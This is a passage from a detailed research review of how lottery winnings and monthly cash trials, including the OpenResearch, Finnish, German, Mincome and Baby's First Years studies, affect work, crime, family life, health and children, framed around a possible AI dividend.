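| Swedish players | Conviction within 7 years | 3.8% | +0.19 | −0.11 to +0.48 |
| US winners | Prison sentence within 7 years | 1.2% | +0.04 | −0.07 to +0.16 |
| Children of Swedish players | Conviction within 10 years | 11.9% | +0.06 | −0.92 to +1.03 |
| Children of US winners | Prison between ages 15 and 25 | 1.3% | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.10 |

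Chance could explain all four increases, so the table does not show that money causes crime. The lower ends of the intervals matter more because they show the largest reduction consistent with the data. Among Swedish adults, $100,000 could have cut the risk of conviction by at most 0.11 percentage points, or about 3% of the average risk. The results were no more encouraging among people with low incomes. Convictions for drug offences fell slightly, but this could easily be due to chance.

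The researchers also compared the effect of prizes with the correlation between income and conviction. Swedes with 10% higher incomes have a risk of conviction 0.30 to 0.39 points lower. A lottery prize that raised income by 10% would reduce the risk by at most 0.08 points. In the earlier version of the paper, which used only Swedish data, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues likewise ruled out an effect one fifth as large as the correlation.

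Most of the correlation must therefore come from something other than a lack of money. Some people have trouble with both work and the law because of addiction or a difficult childhood, and a criminal record makes it harder to earn a living. A shortage of good jobs could also matter, because a steady job takes up time and gives a person something to lose, but lottery studies don't measure the effect of having a job.

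Other researchers have found that benefits do reduce crime. Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith found that young Americans who lost disability payments at 18 later faced more criminal charges. Christian Dustmann and co-authors found that cutting benefits for refugees in Denmark increased property crime. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the conditions attached to such benefits could explain the difference. For example, a payment that offenders can lose gives people a reason to avoid crime as well as money to live on.

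But these other studies also measured the effects of losing income people rely on, while lottery studies measure only the effects of gaining money. A dividend that replaced half of a lost wage would leave people poorer than before, so lottery winners are a poor guide to how they would behave. The evidence is also weak for people who already have a criminal record. Swedish players with a previous conviction had a 13% risk of another within seven years, and the data don't rule out $100,000 cutting that risk by a tenth. Seven-year conviction rates also don't reveal brief changes in crime around payment dates, which researchers have studied in Alaska.

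### Marriage, divorce and births

Lottery money affects when people marry. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, used tax records of more than 888,000 Americans who won at least $1,000 between the ages of 25 and 44. Among single winners, each $100,000 won raised the share who were married a year later by 2.7 percentage points, which is about the share who would normally marry in a year. For prizes above $250,000, the total increase levelled off at almost 9 points. Men and women responded similarly.

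About half of the effect on marriage remained after five years, because some of the couples would have married a little later anyway and others divorced. The effect was largest and most lasting among people who had no earnings before the win, which suggests that many couples put off marriage because they cannot afford the life they think should go with it. But money may also make a winner more attractive as a partner. A universal dividend could help couples who are waiting until they can afford to marry, but it would not give anyone an advantage over other single people.

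Winning the lottery did not make married couples less likely to divorce. Divorce rose somewhat in later years, but only in states where judges can divide a couple's property unequally. In those states, the spouse who won may be able to leave with more than half of the prize.

Winners had children slightly earlier but did not end up with more of them. Each $100,000 won increased the chance of having a child in the following year by 0.4 percentage points, and by 0.9 points among people without children. After five years the difference had disappeared, and Bulman and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than one extra child per 100 winners of $100,000. Only prizes above $1 million seemed to increase family size. Those who had children sooner were unusually likely to be neither working nor studying afterwards, so the money probably helped some parents stay at home with a baby.

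A 2023 Swedish study found about three extra children per 100 winners of $100,000 after five years, with the entire increase among male winners. Men who won were also more likely to marry and less likely to divorce, while women who won were more likely to divorce. Bulman and colleagues looked for the same pattern among Americans who won similar amounts and did not find it. Differences in method alone are unlikely to explain this, and they suspect that the two countries' divorce laws and social customs do. If they are right, the same dividend could affect families differently from one country to another.

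### Neighbours

Researchers can use the Dutch Postcode Lottery to study how one household's win affects its neighbours. Each week the lottery draws a postcode, often part of a single street, and gives cash and a new BMW to residents who bought tickets, while those without tickets get nothing. Peter Kuhn and co-authors reported in 2011 that non-players who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than non-players elsewhere. The winners were no happier six months later, but the comparison included only 223 of them and their prizes averaged about $22,500, so the study could not have detected an effect of the size found in Sweden.

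The Canadian study of bankruptcies near lottery winners fits this pattern. Neighbours who went bankrupt after a larger win nearby owned more valuable houses and cars, which other people could see, but did not have more in cash or pensions.

Some of a winner's extra life satisfaction may also come from being richer than the people around them. A prize raises both absolute and relative wealth, and Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. If relative wealth matters, a payment to everyone might give each person less satisfaction than a prize of the same size.

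### Larger payments and weaker welfare states

A precise estimate of the effect of $100,000 may be of little use for judging the effect of a much larger sum. The table scales up the Swedish confidence intervals on the assumption that ten times the money has ten times the effect. The larger sums are lump sums equivalent to $12,000 and $50,000 a year.

| Outcome | $100,000 | $240,000 | $1 million |
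|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (standard deviations) | −0.04 to +0.03 | −0.09 to +0.06 | −0.38 to +0.26 |
| Heavy drinking (standard deviations) | −0.03 to +0.03 | −0.06 to +0.08 | −0.27 to +0.33 |
| Happiness (standard deviations) | −0.01 to +0.04 | −0.03 to +0.10 | −0.11 to +0.43 |
| Winners' convictions (percentage points) | −0.1 to +0.5 | −0.3 to +1.2 | −1.1 to +4.8 |
| Children's convictions (percentage points) | −0.9 to +1.0 | −2.2 to +2.5 | −9.2 to +10.3 |

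At $12,000 a year, the results for smoking, drinking, mortality and school performance are still precise, and large average effects are unlikely. The result for children's convictions is uncertain, since their risk could fall or rise by about a fifth. At $50,000 a year, even the smoking and drinking results are compatible with effects large enough to matter. The true effects probably level off as prizes grow, so the last column may exaggerate the uncertainty, but few winners received enough money to check this.

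Sweden's welfare state may also explain why prizes had so little effect on health. Swedes have universal health care, so a prize adds little to the treatment they can get. An uninsured American with diabetes might use the same money to buy insulin. Östling and colleagues accept that money is likely to matter more where people have to buy their own care. The welfare state is less likely to explain the crime results, because prizes had no detectable effect on imprisonment in the United States either, where the safety net is weaker.

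Swedish winners also kept their public services, so their results don't suggest that a government could cut health care or schools to pay for a basic income without causing harm.

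## Monthly cash trials in rich countries: work and use of time

Lottery winners usually get their money all at once, whereas most proposals for sharing an AI surplus would pay people regularly. Since 1968, researchers in North America and Europe have given some people monthly cash and compared them with similar people who received little or nothing. Most of these studies were randomised trials.

### The negative income tax experiments

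Between 1968 and 1982, the US government funded four experiments with a negative income tax, covering almost 9,000 families. A negative income tax guarantees each family a minimum income and takes part of it back as the family earns more:

payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $10,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, a family with no earnings receives $10,000, a family that earns $8,000 receives $6,000, and a family that earns $20,000 receives nothing. The first experiment was in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Others followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. Researchers randomly assigned families to a comparison group or to one of several plans, most of which lasted three to five years.

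The economist Philip Robins compared the four sets of results in 1985. On average, husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. The proportional cut was much larger for wives, who had worked far fewer hours. Some of the reported reduction may not have been real, because families that hid earnings from the researchers received larger payments.

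The withdrawal rate makes these results hard to apply to a dividend, because families had more money but also gained less from each extra hour of work. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a dividend of the same size would reduce work. They are a better guide to a basic income funded by wage taxes. Economists could partly separate the two effects by comparing plans with different guarantees and withdrawal rates.

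### Dauphin, a town where everyone could apply

In the American experiments, most of a recipient's neighbours and colleagues got nothing. In the mid-1970s, Canada's Mincome experiment instead offered a guaranteed income for three years to every household in Dauphin, a farming town of about 10,000 people in Manitoba. A family of four with no other income could receive the equivalent of about 19,500 Canadian dollars a year in 2014 money. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so only families with low incomes received one. Mincome also paid randomly chosen families in the city of Winnipeg, whose neighbours could not apply.

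David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated in 2017 that the programme reduced labour-market participation in Dauphin by 11.3 percentage points. By comparing the town with Winnipeg, they attributed about 30% of this fall to people's neighbours also being eligible. Leaving a job may carry less stigma when others in town are doing the same, and free time is more enjoyable when friends also have some. On these figures, the same payments to scattered individuals would have reduced participation by about 7.9 points.

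If the estimate is right, trials that pay scattered individuals understate how much less people would work if everyone were paid. But the estimate comes from comparing one farming town with Winnipeg, and the two differed in many other ways, including the jobs available. A local downturn during those three years would also look like an effect of neighbours being paid.

The governments behind Mincome ended it without analysing most of the data from Dauphin. Decades later, the economist Evelyn Forget used Manitoba's health insurance records to compare the town's residents with similar people elsewhere in the province. She reported in 2011 that hospital stays in Dauphin had fallen by 8.5% relative to the comparison group, particularly stays for accidents, injuries and mental health problems. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, by Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, cites the mental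 health result as part of the evidence that a secure income reduces distress. Forget's comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because Dauphin was not chosen at random and something else could have changed there at the same time.

### The OpenResearch trial

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a US trial that ran from November 2020 to October 2023. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group that Sam Altman helped to fund, worked with two other non-profits that paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) analyses how the payments affected work. The payments did not shrink as people earned more, so the trial comes close to measuring the income effect alone.

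Participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived in and around Dallas and Chicago or in nearby rural counties, and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. Their average household income before the trial was $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40%. The invitation letters mentioned only "$50 or more" a month, and everyone received $50 for a while before some were randomly selected to get $1,000. This gave the comparison group a reason to stay, and 96% of participants answered the final main survey. Most also let the researchers look up their earnings in state payroll records.

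Recipients' own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's, a difference of about 5%. Incomes rose quickly in both groups, so recipients still earned more than before the trial, but less than they would have without the payments. The $1,800 estimate combines survey answers with payroll records. Its largest part is a difference of about $1,600 in wages, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

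Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have a job. The gap was 2.3 points in surveys alone and 6.6 in payroll records, perhaps partly because the records leave out contract and gig work. The 4.1-point figure measures employment, although Vivalt and colleagues call it a fall in labour-market participation, and recipients were more likely than the comparison group to look for a job. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week on average, counting people without a job as working zero hours.

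Recipients' partners also worked less, by about as much in total as the recipients did. Only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, so the cut per partner may have been considerably larger. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it is less certain than the main results. Households earned about $3,200 a year less, or 28 cents for every dollar they received, with the recipient accounting for 16 of those cents.

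Most of the reduction came from people being out of work, rather than from employees working shorter weeks or giving up a second job. Many low-paid jobs have fixed hours, and 44% of the participants who had a job before the trial wanted to work either more or fewer hours. Someone who wants to drop one shift a week may have to either keep all their shifts or quit.

The gap between the groups grew during the trial and then narrowed towards the end, when recipients also did more to look for work. After the payments stopped, payroll records still showed lower employment and earnings among recipients, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

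### What recipients did with the time

Participants filled in diaries on their phones that covered 24 hours in 15-minute steps. According to the diaries, recipients worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week, close to the figure from the surveys. They spent more of that time on leisure than on anything else, and some on travel other than commuting. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving their skills, and the data rule out even small increases in these. The time they spent with friends, with children or alone also hardly changed. The only clear difference in whom they spent time with was that they saw less of their boss, and that could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

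Vivalt and colleagues asked about 35 aspects of job quality, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment by managers, and found no overall improvement among recipients. They could rule out an average wage increase of more than 58 cents an hour. Supporters of basic income often argue that a financial cushion lets people wait for a better job, and recipients did take longer to find work, with an average spell out of work of 8.6 months instead of 7.8. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently but sent fewer applications.

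The results for education and business are less conclusive. Recipients in their twenties seemed to study slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and older recipients seemed to study slightly less. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but they were not significantly more likely to start one, though a modest increase of up to 2.5 percentage points cannot be ruled out. The businesses they started were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in a block of flats.

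Responses varied by group, though these comparisons are less reliable because so many were made. People in their twenties and people without a university degree cut back on work more, while older participants changed little. Income fell more among participants above the poverty line than among those below it, in line with the larger earnings losses among richer lottery winners.

### Comparing the response with lottery winners

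A loss of 28 cents per dollar is well below the 50 cents that American lottery winners' households gave up per dollar of yearly unearned income. But the lottery figure assumes that winners spread the prize over the rest of their lives. If OpenResearch recipients had done the same, they would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 more a month.

Recipients built up little or no extra wealth. They reported spending $284 more a month, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher because people tend to underreport spending in surveys. Even if each had saved $5,000 over the three years, the top of the range that Vivalt and colleagues consider plausible, the household response would rise only to about 33 cents. Recipients treated the temporary payment much like ordinary income, so the trial may be a better guide to a permanent payment than its three-year limit suggests,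 although few people would give up a career for money that will soon stop.

### Why the researchers still rate the payments as good value

Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the payments produce about 96 cents of benefit for each dollar they cost the public. Their measure, the marginal value of public funds, divides what a programme is worth to its recipients by its net cost to the government. A dollar in cash is worth a dollar to the recipient. It costs the government about $1.04, because recipients' households earn less and so pay about 4 cents less in tax. The ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.96.

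The 28 cents in lost earnings do not count as a loss to the household, because recipients chose to work less and presumably valued the time at least as much as the pay. The tax loss is small because low-income Americans pay little income tax. Most of it is payroll tax, which is roughly 15% of wages, or about 4 cents on 28 cents of earnings.

Payments to better-off people would be worse value on this measure. If a household earned 50 cents less for each dollar it received and paid 30% tax on its wages, the government would lose 15 cents in tax per dollar paid out, and the ratio would fall to 0.87. The calculation also leaves out any long-term effects on recipients' children.

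### Finland

Finland's trial instead tested whether removing the penalties and paperwork attached to benefits leads people to work more. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month in place of their basic unemployment benefit, which was worth about the same after tax. Recipients no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the full payment if they found one. Those who stayed out of work were no richer than before, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of having more money.

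Recipients had much more to gain financially from taking a job. For a job paying 2,000 euros a month, the average recipient would have lost 43% of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits, compared with 66% under the ordinary rules. Yet *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that in the first year recipients worked an average of only 1.5 days more than the comparison group's 49 days (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +5.4 days).

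In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 more days than the comparison group. But Finland tightened its unemployment rules at the start of that year, and the new rules affected the comparison group more. The evaluators could not separate the effect of the new rules from that of the basic income. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) gave a similar figure of six days for November 2017 to October 2018.

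Stronger incentives may have had little effect because some recipients could not find an employer willing to hire them. About a third had only basic education, and many had been out of work for a long time. Most recipients kept using employment services at a high rate even though they were free to stop, probably in part because people on training and work programmes received extra money.

In a phone survey near the end of the trial, recipients reported being more satisfied with their lives and less depressed and lonely than the comparison group. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group took part, so the two sets of respondents may have differed in ways unrelated to the payments. Prescription records avoid this problem. Salokangas and colleagues cite an analysis that found recipients may have bought 8% to 11% fewer psychiatric drugs. Their own study also suggests a reduction,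 but most outcomes returned to the comparison group's level after the trial ended.

### Germany

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen (basic income pilot project) appears to contradict the American result. From 2021 to 2024, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid participants 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, funded by about 140,000 donors. The main analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 other people. The first results, published in April 2025, attracted attention because recipients had not withdrawn from work. BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income, described the trial as showing "no reduction in work effort".

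The detailed results in Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, are less clear-cut. The table sets them beside the American ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | OpenResearch, United States | Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 | 1,580 |
| Change in weekly hours | −1.3 (−2.5 to −0.1) | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |
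| Change in share with a job, in percentage points | −4.1 (−7.4 to −0.8) | −0.3 (−5.2 to +4.6) |
| Change in recipient's pay per dollar or euro received | −0.14 (−0.29 to +0.02) | −0.12 (−0.30 to +0.06) |

The German pay figure includes employers' social insurance contributions, so the last row is only a rough comparison. The estimated fall in hours was the same in both countries. Only the American estimate is statistically significant, largely because the German trial had about a tenth as many recipients. The German data cannot rule out a fall in employment as large as the 4.1 points found in the United States.

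There may still be a real difference in how people cut back. The German estimates suggest a shift from full-time to part-time work, with little sign of people leaving work altogether. Compared with the control group, full-time employment fell by about 5 percentage points and part-time employment rose by 3, though chance could explain either change. Many German employees have a legal right to request shorter hours, which may make it easier to work less without resigning.

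The two trials also selected different people. Both recruited adults aged 21 to 40, but the Germans all lived alone when they joined, so they had no partner at home who could also work less. In the United States, partners accounted for much of the lost household income. The German trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits and required a net monthly income between 1,100 and 2,600 euros, so most participants already had steady work and averaged more than 37 hours a week. In the American trial, only 58% had a job at the start. The German participants were also volunteers, drawn from more than two million applicants, and about half of them supported a universal basic income, so some may have wanted to show that recipients keep working.

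As in the United States, the German recipients' careers kept progressing, but more slowly than those of the comparison group. Recipients' weekly hours rose by 1.4 from before the trial, while the comparison group's rose by 2.8. The difference in pay between the groups was largest in the middle of the trial. Recipients also applied for fewer other jobs and were no more likely to change employer.

Germany lost more government revenue than the United States, even though its estimated fall in pay was smaller, because it takes a larger share of wages. Income tax and social insurance payments fell by about 90 euros a month per recipient, or roughly 8 cents per euro paid out. This estimate is also too uncertain to rule out no fall at all.

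The wellbeing results are much stronger. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) reports that recipients' general life satisfaction improved by 0.35 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Recipients saved about a third of the money, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Eighteen months after the last payment, almost all of the overall gain in wellbeing remained, although recipients were no longer clearly more satisfied with their income.

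These effects are surprisingly large. At the rate found among Swedish lottery winners, a prize of the same total value would raise life satisfaction by only about 0.02 standard deviations. The OpenResearch payments improved wellbeing only in the first year. Bohmann and colleagues argue that a monthly payment is harder to get used to than a lump sum. They also argue that people living alone had full control over the money, while American recipients shared theirs with two other people on average.

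Participants' views of basic income may also have influenced their answers, since recipients knew they were being paid and everyone knew what the trial was testing. Bohmann and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results. Sleep improved and the gains lasted, which makes it less likely that recipients were simply being polite. But all these outcomes are self-reported. The researchers had planned to measure a stress hormone in hair samples, but too few participants provided usable ones.

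### Compton and other small payments

In Compton, California, a trial paid about 700 low-income households an average of roughly $450 a month for two years, with about 1,400 households for comparison. Sidhya Balakrishnan and co-authors reported in 2024 that overall employment did not change significantly, but among people who had worked part-time before the trial, labour-market participation fell by 13 percentage points. Households' income from other sources and their spending also fell, which suggests that families used some of the money to save or pay off debts.

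Other US trials with smaller payments have found no significant effect on employment. They include one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year, and Baby's First Years, which gave low-income mothers $333 a month. These results do not necessarily conflict with the OpenResearch trial, because a smaller payment should have a smaller effect, which is harder to detect. Vivalt and colleagues calculated a similar response per dollar in Baby's First Years and the OpenResearch trial.

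### Dependence or choice

The American Enterprise Institute's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (November 2026) sums up one view of payments like these in its title. Critics can cite several results from the OpenResearch trial. Recipients and their partners worked less, the effect grew for much of the trial, and the researchers found no improvement in job quality and no significant gain in education to make up for the lost work. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment programmes, gives the study its highest quality rating but classes the programme's longer-term effect on employment as unfavourable. That classification is fair if the payments are judged as a job programme, but they were not designed as one.

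Supporters emphasise that the reduction in work is small and that people chose it. *Right on Time* (2026), a report by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, describes parents in Shreveport, Louisiana, who cut overtime and second jobs to spend more time with their children. That may well have happened in Shreveport, but the average OpenResearch recipient spent no more time on childcare and was not mainly giving up a second job. The better argument for supporters is that leisure has value too. Someone in a tiring, badly paid job benefits from using part of the money to rest.

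Both sides can exaggerate what other people expected. Susann Fiedler, one of the German researchers, said in an interview with WU Vienna that the public and academic experts had greatly overestimated how much recipients would cut back on work. But when Vivalt and colleagues asked American economists to predict the OpenResearch results, the economists came fairly close on employment and hours, though they were too optimistic about wages and education.

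If the payments made people dependent, recipients would struggle to return to work when the money stopped. In both the American and German trials, the gap in work narrowed towards the end, which suggests that most people were adjusting to a temporary payment and had not lost the ability or desire to work. The negative income tax experiments give more reason for concern. In 2018, David Price and Jae Song followed up families from Seattle and Denver after four decades and found that adults who had been offered payments earned an average of about $1,800 a year less after the experiment ended. Most of the difference arose between the ages of 50 and 60, so the payments may have led some people to retire earlier.

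## Monthly cash trials in rich countries: health, stress, children and drug use

Among American men who reach 40, the richest live nearly 15 years longer than the poorest. If money itself causes even a small part of that gap, $1,000 a month for three years should make people slightly healthier. The OpenResearch trial, which paid this amount, was large enough to detect a slight improvement.

### Health in the OpenResearch trial

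For *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller, Rhodes and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on stress, anxiety, depression and physical health, collected food diaries, and checked outside records for unpaid medical bills and deaths. Nurses and other trained staff also visited 1,206 participants at home to measure their weight and blood pressure and take blood. A laboratory tested the samples for cholesterol, inflammation and A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Participants' health and access to care had plenty of room to improve. At the start, 29% had no health insurance, 27% had skipped care because of its cost and about 40% were obese.

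Recipients' physical health did not improve. Miller and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations in both self-reports and clinical measurements. The clinical evidence is weaker, because 63% of invited recipients gave a sample but only 55% of the comparison group did, and most samples were taken two to four months after the payments ended. Still, cholesterol and blood sugar change slowly, so a substantial improvement would probably still have been detectable. Deaths were too rare at this age to rule out even a 79% reduction.

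Recipients did use more medical care:

| Over a year, unless stated | Comparison group | Difference for recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Had any emergency visit | 24% | +2.5 percentage points |
| Emergency visits per person | 0.58 | +0.11 |
| Hospital stays per person | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Saw a dentist | 48% | +4.9 percentage points |
| Medical spending per month | $177 | +$20 |

The extra hospital visits more likely reflect treatment that recipients would otherwise have put off than more frequent illness, because their other health measures did not get worse. Recipients did not feel that care had become easier to afford, perhaps because a first visit to the dentist often reveals the need for a second. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income Americans, raises spending on care about seven times as much as the cash did.

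Swedish lottery winners' health did not improve either, and one possible reason is that their health care was free. The American result makes that explanation less convincing, since many of the American participants had no insurance. Those who had skipped care before the trial showed some signs of better access to care, but no significant improvement in health.

In *Money for Nothing*, the sociologist Conley (2026) suggests two other reasons. Three years of payments may be too short to undo the damage that poverty does to health over decades. The participants may also not have been poor enough for the money to improve their health. When Brazil increased its payments to the extremely poor in 2012, hospital stays fell by 8% and deaths by 14%, and recipients spent about 50% more on medicines. Most poor Americans can already get some food and emergency treatment through public programmes. If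 Conley is right, an AI dividend would do most for the health of people who had lost nearly all their income.

Stress and mental distress fell, but only for a year. J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Health Outcomes* reports that recipients scored 0.64 points lower on a stress scale from 0 to 40 than the roughly 18.6 they would otherwise have scored, and 0.70 points lower on a 24-point scale of mental distress. Recipients also had much less trouble affording food in the first year. The mental health gains disappeared by the second year, and by the end of the trial recipients were no better able to meet their food needs than the comparison group. Over the whole trial, Miller and colleagues could rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, though their average gives most weight to the later surveys.

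### Alcohol and drugs

Critics of unconditional cash often expect recipients to spend it on alcohol and drugs. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients drank on about 0.3 more days a month than the comparison group, but the total number of drinks did not differ significantly, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024) reported that families drank less in a trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts. It said the same of the OpenResearch trial, which is not quite right.

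But recipients reported 20% less drinking that interfered with their responsibilities and 53% fewer days of taking painkillers they had not been prescribed (81% fewer among men). None of the differences in the full sample remains significant once Miller and colleagues adjust for the number of outcomes they tested, so the results are better evidence against widespread harm than for a benefit.

In Chelsea, a lottery decided which low-income residents received up to $400 a month between November 2020 and August 2021. Sumit Agarwal, Benjamin Cook and Jeffrey Liebman studied hospital records, which do not depend on people being honest about drugs. They reported in 2024 that recipients made 27% fewer emergency visits than people who lost the draw. Visits related to substance use were 87% lower, a figure Axios highlighted. But these visits were rare in both groups, at about 15 per 1,000 people in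 the comparison group and 2 per 1,000 among recipients. The comparison group had just over 1,100 people, so it made fewer than 20 such visits, and a few people who went repeatedly could account for many of them.

Emergency visits fell in Chelsea but rose in the OpenResearch trial. Timing may explain the difference, since Chelsea's payments came at the height of the pandemic and most of the OpenResearch payments came later. Massachusetts also insures almost all its residents, so people there may have had less postponed treatment to catch up on. Nobody has tested either explanation. In surveys, Chelsea's recipients did not report better physical or mental health.

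### Household finances and children

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenResearch recipients' spending also varied less from month to month. Recipients rated their financial health higher at first, but by the third year their ratings were no better than the comparison group's. They had built up $1,000 to $2,300 more in savings and other financial assets than the comparison group, but they had also borrowed more, largely to buy cars, so their net worth was if anything about $1,000 lower. Bankruptcies and missed payments did not change.

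Most of the extra spending went to food, rent and transport. Gifts and loans to relatives and charity rose by the largest percentage, 25%, or $22 a month. Recipients were about 10% more likely to move to a new home.

More than 4,000 children lived in participants' households. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received $1,000 a month spent 12.6% more on clothes, baby items and other things for their children. Their scores on a parenting questionnaire improved by about 0.05 standard deviations, mainly because they supervised their children more closely. OpenResearch announced "clear improvements in parenting quality", which overstates such a small effect, though the effect was larger among parents who started below the poverty line.

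The same parents reported more stress and behaviour problems in their children, especially girls and children aged 5 to 17. Krause and colleagues suggest that parents who supervise more closely notice more problems. School records are a partial check because they do not depend on what parents notice. Attendance, suspensions and repeated years did not clearly change, so the children's behaviour probably did not get much worse, but there was no sign of improvement at school either. Miller and colleagues report in the latest summary of their paper that the payments had no effect on the health of children in the household.

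### Why the gains faded

Getting used to the money does not explain the lost gains well. The German recipients and the Swedish lottery winners kept their gains, so people do not always adapt. Adaptation also fits poorly with the results on food, because the question was whether food ran out before the end of the month, and getting used to feeling secure would not change the answer.

OpenResearch points to the economy instead. Federal pandemic aid may have strengthened the effect of the cash in the first year. Inflation then rose, and the aid, including an expanded Child Tax Credit worth up to $3,600 a year per child, ended. Both groups faced the same prices and lost the same aid, so these changes matter only if they altered how much difference $1,000 made. US consumer prices rose by about 18% over the three years, so the last payment bought about 15% less than the first, which could shrink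 a benefit but not remove it. Losing other aid should, if anything, have made the $1,000 more valuable.

An earlier trial in Stockton, California, also casts doubt on the pandemic as the main explanation. It paid $500 a month from early 2019, and Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that recipients had better psychological health before the pandemic. Mental health therefore improved in the first year of both trials, although Stockton's was before the pandemic and OpenResearch's was in the middle of it.

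How recipients used the money may explain more. OpenResearch recipients paid more rent, had higher monthly debt payments and saved little. A person with a better flat and a newer car may live more comfortably but worry just as much about bills. German recipients, whose gains lasted, saved more of their money. The two trials differed in other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

Recipients also knew that the payments would stop. Bartik and colleagues think this may partly explain why financial confidence had gone by the third year. It does not explain well why the mental health gains had gone by the second year, when many months of payments remained. German recipients also knew when their payments would end, yet they kept their gains. A permanent dividend would remove the worry about the money stopping, but people could still take on commitments that use up the whole payment.

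*Addressing Nutrition And Food Insecurity Among Black Households In Georgia* (2026) describes a guaranteed-income programme whose effects on food security grew rather than faded between the first and second years. About 40% of recipients had little or no trouble affording food, compared with 14% of the comparison group. The comparison group's low figure shows that these households had a great deal of unmet need, which fits Conley's argument that money helps most where people lack the basics.

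### Baby's First Years

The Baby's First Years trial tested whether extra money in early childhood improves children's development. Between May 2018 and July 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St Paul. They randomly chose 400 to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20. The larger payment added nearly a fifth to the mothers' average income of about $21,000 a year.

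The first result raised hopes because, at about age one, babies in the $333 group had more of the fast brain activity that earlier research had linked to better language and thinking, according to Maryland Today's *Study Finds Cash Support to Moms Boosts Babies’ Brain Development*. Researchers measured it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through a cap of sensors. But the pandemic had interrupted the home visits, and fewer than half of the children had usable recordings. The researchers later acknowledged in Baby’s First Years' *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026) that they had too little data to test each type of brain wave separately.

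Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues found no effect on children's brain activity at age four. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children’s Development*, found no significant effect on language, self-control or social and emotional problems either. Conley adds that the payments did not improve the mothers' mental health or the children's overall health. But mothers in the $333 group spent more money on their children and more time on early learning with them, according to the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Regular, Monthly Unconditional Cash Gift Increases Families’ Time and Money on Children* (2025).

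The team planned the age-four tests to detect effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, but earlier research on welfare programmes and tax credits had led them to expect about 0.20. They could therefore have missed a modest benefit, though a large one is unlikely.

Benefits may also take longer to appear. Krause and colleagues cite evidence that American babies whose families received a larger tax refund in the baby's first year went on to do better at school and earn more as adults. Children in Cherokee families that received casino dividends had fewer emotional and behavioural problems as teenagers.

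Baby's First Years reports that its payments eventually ran for 76 months, so even families with the youngest children had received their last payment by about the end of 2025. The July 2026 plan covers follow-ups at ages six and eight, but the team does not appear to have published its main results for either age.

### One-off payments

During the pandemic, Ania Jaroszewicz and co-authors randomly assigned more than 5,000 low-income Americans to receive a single payment of $2,000, a single payment of $500 or nothing. For the typical participant, $2,000 was about two months of household income. Recipients spent more, and many said they wanted the money for bills or housing. But in surveys over the next 15 weeks they reported no improvement in their finances, mood or health, and on some measures they felt slightly worse than people who had received nothing.

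The researchers think that receiving some money, but not enough, made people more aware of the needs they still could not meet. For example, someone with three overdue bills and $500 may have to decide which two to leave unpaid. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing a result they had not expected.

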